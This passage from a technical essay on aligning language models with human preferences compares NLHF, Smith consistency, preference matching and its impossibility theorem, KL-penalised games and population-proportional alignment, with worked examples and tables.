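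A simple remedy is to run the network on both orders and average the estimate for y when y comes first with 1 minus the estimate for y' when y' comes first. The result is antisymmetric by construction, and with this type of bias it also has the correct majority. This requires evaluating each pair twice. Ahmed and colleagues guarantee antisymmetry by storing one number for each pair and defining the reverse comparison as 1 minus that number. Response order also matters when collecting labels. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' result for indifferent people assumes that they choose at random, which is more plausible if the order of the responses is random too.

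Antisymmetry also reduces the compute needed for training, because both players have the same equilibrium policies and developers can train one model against itself. In the two-cycle game with tripled wins they would need two models, because the opponent's equilibrium policy gives the upper cycle 32% and the lower one 68%, the reverse of the first player's. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, study players who care about the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average. With risk adjustment, the two players' payoffs generally no longer add up to a constant, but the researchers proved that for a broad class of risk measures the game keeps enough structure for self-play to find the equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium doesn't ensure Smith consistency, since a risk-averse player may prefer a guaranteed narrow loss to a fair gamble,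 as the loss-averse player did.

### How much the Smith set excludes

Smith consistency is less useful when the Smith set is large, because it rules out only responses outside the set. Liu and coauthors conjecture that if a fixed number of labelers rank the responses by a Luce model with bounded weights, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The corresponding statement is known for random graphs. They see this as a sign that NLHF could preserve preferences for every response, but it would also mean that Smith consistency rules out nothing.

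Like the theorem on winning responses, the conjecture assumes a few labelers and a huge number of responses, so it may not apply to the preference shares of a whole population. But a poor response can get into the Smith set by beating just one of its members 0.51 to 0.49, even if it loses to all the others by wide margins.

The equilibrium is usually much more selective than the Smith set. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four on average, under various assumptions about preferences. Maximal lotteries also never include an alternative when everyone prefers a particular other one to it, though the Smith set can. If the Smith set contains nearly every response, the model's protection against poor responses has to come from these properties of the raw-share game, which Smith consistency alone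 does not guarantee.

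## Why no smooth payoff reproduces the distribution of preferences

Smith consistency doesn't require the model's probabilities to match the proportions in which people favour the responses. Preference matching does. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, defined the target for populations that follow the BTL model:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(y')) over all responses y')

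With two responses, this preference-matching policy chooses each with probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. With more than two, the probabilities of any two responses have the same ratio as the shares of people who prefer each one when comparing just those two. For example, if 62.5% of people prefer y1 to y2, 71.4% prefer y1 to y3, and 60% prefer y2 to y3, then π* gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

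### Whether to match preferences

Xiao and colleagues start from a prompt on which 51% of labelers prefer y1 and 49% prefer y2. Even if the reward model represents this split perfectly, a policy that maximises the reward always gives y1. They argue that such a policy misleads people who use it to make decisions, such as a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that such policies are also unstable. If the split moves from 51/49 to 49/51, RLHF and NLHF both switch from always giving y1 to always giving y2, while a proportional policy barely changes.

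When each user asks only once, preference matching satisfies fewer users than always giving the response the majority prefers. If 90% of people prefer y1, a model that always gives y1 satisfies 90% of users. A model that gives y1 90% of the time satisfies only 82%, because its choice of response doesn't depend on which one each user prefers. For a 51/49 split, the figures are 51% and 50.02%. The loss is therefore very small when preferences are almost evenly split, which is also when the case for matching is strongest.

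π* is the wrong target for questions of fact, because a mistake that 10% of labelers prefer would appear in 10% of responses. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

The probabilities under π* also depend on how many paraphrases of each response are included. If we add nine paraphrases of y2 to the 51/49 example, and people like each one exactly as much as the original, the ten versions together get 91% of the probability, even though no one's preferences have changed. Maximal lotteries avoid this when everyone ranks the paraphrases next to one another.

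Meaningless text causes the same problem on a larger scale. Almost all possible strings are meaningless, and even with low rewards they can together receive more probability than the sensible responses. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B directly towards π*, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF.

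### The impossibility theorem

Under the BTL model without ties, the response with the highest reward beats every other response, so a Condorcet-consistent game always assigns it probability 1. In the three-response example, the solution is therefore (1, 0, 0), while preference matching requires (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Any payoff that achieves preference matching must violate the condition in Theorem 3.1.

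Theorem 5.1 of Shi and colleagues adds that giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't help. It covers games with these payoffs:

- If both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
- If they give different responses yi and yj, the payoff is f(π*i/π*j), where f is smooth.
- C and f are the same for every π* and for every number of responses n.

No smooth payoff function that depends only on the ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* can make π* the unique Nash solution for every π* that gives all responses positive probability. The payoff is restricted to ratios because developers can learn them by comparing two responses, while the probabilities themselves depend on a sum over all possible responses. Uniqueness matters because, if all payoffs were equal, every policy would be a solution, including π*.

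Under the BTL model, the preference share is x/(1+x), where x is the ratio of the two probabilities. Applying a smooth Ψ to the share therefore gives a smooth function of x, and by Corollary 5.4, no smooth payoff mapping achieves preference matching.

The proof begins by showing that π* must earn the same payoff against every response. Suppose the opponent's equilibrium policy left one response out. There would then be too few equations to pin down the first player's probabilities, and the first player could shift its policy slightly without lowering its guaranteed payoff. That would contradict uniqueness. So, writing π for π*, the quantity

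C·πj + (sum over i ≠ j of πi·f(πi/πj))

must be the same for every j.

Now move a little probability from one response to another. The payoffs against any two remaining responses must change by the same amount. Let h(x) = f(x) + x·f′(x), and let p and q be the probabilities of those two remaining responses. Taking the change to zero shows that h(x/p) − h(x/q) cannot depend on x. Shi and colleagues conclude that h is constant, which gives

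f(x) = C2/x + C3

for some constants C2 and C3. With this f, the payoff of π* against yj is C3 + (C + (n−1)C2 − C3)·πj. This is the same for all j only if C3 = C + (n−1)C2. Since none of the constants may depend on n, C2 must be zero. But then every payoff equals C and the solution isn't unique.

The argument that h is constant has a gap. Shi and colleagues apply the relation repeatedly until the argument of h shrinks to zero, and they assume that h has a finite limit there. The function h(x) = K log x plus a constant also satisfies the relation but has no such limit. It adds K log x to f, which is a familiar term because log x is the log-odds payoff. The equal-payoff condition rules out this term when π* has three different probabilities. The term contributes −K log πj to the payoff against yj, so K log πj would have to equal a linear function of πj for every response. A logarithm and a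 straight line meet at most twice, so K must be zero.

Using a different Ψ for each number of responses fails too. In the Ψ game, two identical responses get Ψ(1/2), the same payoff as two different responses that tie, so C must equal f(1) = C2 + C3. Substituting this into C3 = C + (n−1)C2 gives n·C2 = 0, so all the payoffs are equal again. The argument above needs four responses, but it extends to three if we increase one weight alone instead of moving probability between two responses. We can do this because the equal-payoff equations still hold when we multiply all the probabilities by the same factor.

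With exactly two responses, the mapping Ψ(t) = (1−t)(2t−1)² achieves preference matching whenever there is no tie. If y1 is preferred to y2 60% of the time, y1 earns 0.016 against y2, y2 earns 0.024 against y1, and identical responses earn nothing. The first player's only equilibrium policy then gives y1 60% of the time. This payoff is strange because the less preferred response earns more, and it stops working once there is a third response.

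### A payoff that depends on the number of responses

If the payoff for identical responses can differ from the payoff for a tie and can depend on n, matching becomes possible for any n. Shi and colleagues give an example with −π*j/π*i for different responses and n−1 for identical ones. For π* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the first player's payoffs are:

| First player gives | Opponent gives y1 | Opponent gives y2 | Opponent gives y3 |
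|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| y2 | −1.67 | 2 | −0.67 |
| y3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

Against y1, π* earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, and it also earns 0 against y2 and y3. Every other policy earns less than 0 against at least one response, so π* is the only solution. The first player gains by giving the same response as the opponent, and the penalties for a mismatch are largest for unpopular responses.

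Developers could learn the penalties from comparisons, because π*j/π*i equals (1−t)/t when a share t prefers yi to yj. The diagonal is harder to set because it depends on n, the number of possible responses. If a developer believes there are ten responses when there are three, and enters 9 instead of 2, the solution becomes (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). Larger overestimates push it closer to uniform. For a language model, n is enormous and nobody knows which strings to count.

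In Shi and colleagues' other example, the payoff is π*i + π*j, minus 1 when the responses are identical. Calculating it requires the actual probabilities, so a developer would have to know the distribution the game is meant to produce before setting it up.

### Changing the game

Real training usually includes a KL penalty, which Theorem 5.1 leaves out. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a game in which both players pay for moving away from the reference model:

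max over π of min over π' of (average payoff − τ·KL(π, reference) + τ·KL(π', reference))

With log-odds payoffs and BTL preferences, this game reduces to RLHF with a KL penalty, so the solution is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/τ). If the reference model is uniform and τ = 1, the solution equals π*.

Both conditions matter. With a uniform reference but τ = 0.1, the solution in the running example gives y1 99.4% of the time. With τ = 1 and a reference model that gives the three responses probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the solution is (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), which reverses the population's order. Actual reference models are far from uniform. In experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and found that the reference model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that differences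 in length are the cause, because a text's probability tends to fall exponentially with its length.

Using the raw preference share as the payoff can also come close to matching. With two responses, a uniform reference and τ = 1/4, the penalised game gives the preferred response 59.9% of the time when 60% prefer it, and 83% when 90% do. τ = 1/4 works in close contests because the log-odds of the preference share are nearly four times its margin over 1/2 there, but no single τ matches both cases exactly.

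Xiao and colleagues' own method modifies RLHF and needs no game. They add a function R of each response's probability to that response's reward, and they prove that the optimum is π* if and only if R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimisation. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the method maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on each. This is the same objective as RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference, which produced nonsense on OPT-1.3B.

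Their working version applies the entropy term only to responses that the reference model considers likely enough, and keeps the usual KL penalty for the rest. Among the likely responses, the optimum keeps π*'s relative probabilities. This version reduced their measure of mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These are substantial improvements, but the trained models are still some way from the theoretical optimum.

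Any method that reaches π* loses strict Smith consistency, because π* gives every response positive probability. In the running example, the Smith set contains only y1, and π* puts half of its probability on other responses. The conflict is between preference matching and strict Smith consistency themselves, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, keep some diversity for a different reason. In their setting, the model gives k responses and the user picks the best. NLHF can collapse onto one majority response, which makes the extra samples redundant, so they propose a game with k+1 players. Each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium each player gets 1/(k+1), and no rival response can get more than this share against k samples from the policy. The samples therefore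 win at least k/(k+1) of the time, which is the best guarantee possible in general.

This game doesn't match preferences either, though it can come close. Suppose k = 2, everyone firmly prefers one of two responses, and players who give the same response divide its supporters equally. If 51% of people prefer y1, the symmetric equilibrium gives y1 53% of the time. If at least two thirds prefer y1, the equilibrium always gives y1, and the minority's preference is not represented at all.

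### What to match when preferences don't fit a reward

Outside the BTL model there is no agreed definition of π*, and each method has its own target. The population from the first section, whose first choices split 40/20/40 and whose majorities form a cycle, shows how much they differ. The rows that involve a reference model assume a uniform one, with τ = 1:

| Method | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
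| NLHF without a penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| RLHF with the matching regulariser | 0.427 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| Log-odds game with KL penalties | 0.405 | 0.227 | 0.368 |
| Markov chain | 0.394 | 0.249 | 0.357 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The matching regulariser reproduces whatever the fitted reward implies, including its mistaken ranking of y1 above y3. Xiao and colleagues also consider replacing the exponential in the BTL model with another increasing function g, but this is equivalent to using log g(r) as the reward, so the modified model still can't represent a cycle.

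Koriyama and Liang's Markov chain uses pairwise payoffs directly. It starts from a response and repeatedly replaces it with a new one, drawn with probability proportional to reference × exp(payoff of the new response against the current one). With log-odds payoffs, the exponential is the odds that people prefer the new response to the current one. From y1, the weights for y1, y2 and y3 are 1, 0.25 and 1.5, so the chain moves to y3 55% of the time. The target is the chain's long-run distribution, which Koriyama and Liang prove is unique. The chain approaches it exponentially fast. Under the BTL model, the relative weights don't depend on the current response, so the chain reaches reference × exp(reward) in one step.

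They also prove that the chain and the penalised game agree to first order when preferences are nearly BTL. The two stay close in the table even though the cycle is strong. Since neither is based on an independent definition of what the spread of preferences should be, their agreement is only weak evidence that they give the right target.

Koriyama and Liang see an advantage in refining a response until the user is satisfied. In their example, three annotators have cyclic rankings and NLHF gives each response a third of the time. An annotator needs three samples on average to see their favourite, but only two if each refinement moves to the response that most annotators prefer to the current one. However, going through the three responses in random order without repeats would also take two on average, so the example doesn't show that the preference information helps.

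Population-proportional alignment, the method of Kim and colleagues, targets the share of people who rank each response first. Pairwise comparisons don't always determine these shares. If half of the population ranks the responses y1, y2, y3 and the other half ranks them y3, y2, y1, every pair is tied and π* gives each response a third, yet nobody ranks y2 first. A few people with other rankings could break the ties without changing much else. So π* need not match the distribution of people's favourites, even when the BTL model fits the pairwise preferences perfectly.

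Pairwise shares do set an upper limit on each response's first-choice share. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest preference share against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u, and their policy gives each response a probability proportional to it. In the cyclic population the limits are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Since they add up to 1, they equal the first-choice shares. In the BTL example they add up to 1.29, and the policy is (0.49, 0.29, 0.22) instead of π*. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its first-choice share in all populations.

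First choices are a narrow summary of opinion because they don't show whether people can tolerate the alternatives. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues propose broader criteria. Two of them, preference matching and preference equivalence, are meant to preserve the ratios between preferences where possible, and RLHF satisfies both. RLHF fails a third, group preference matching, which requires fairness between subgroups even when preferences are cyclic.

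Kim and colleagues measured how much proportionality lowers a policy's win rate, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Their policy beat a uniformly random choice 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. It gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while RLHF and NLHF gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. Developers can choose a policy between these extremes by multiplying each weight u by exp(βu). As β grows, the win rate rises to 78% and the guaranteed share falls to zero.
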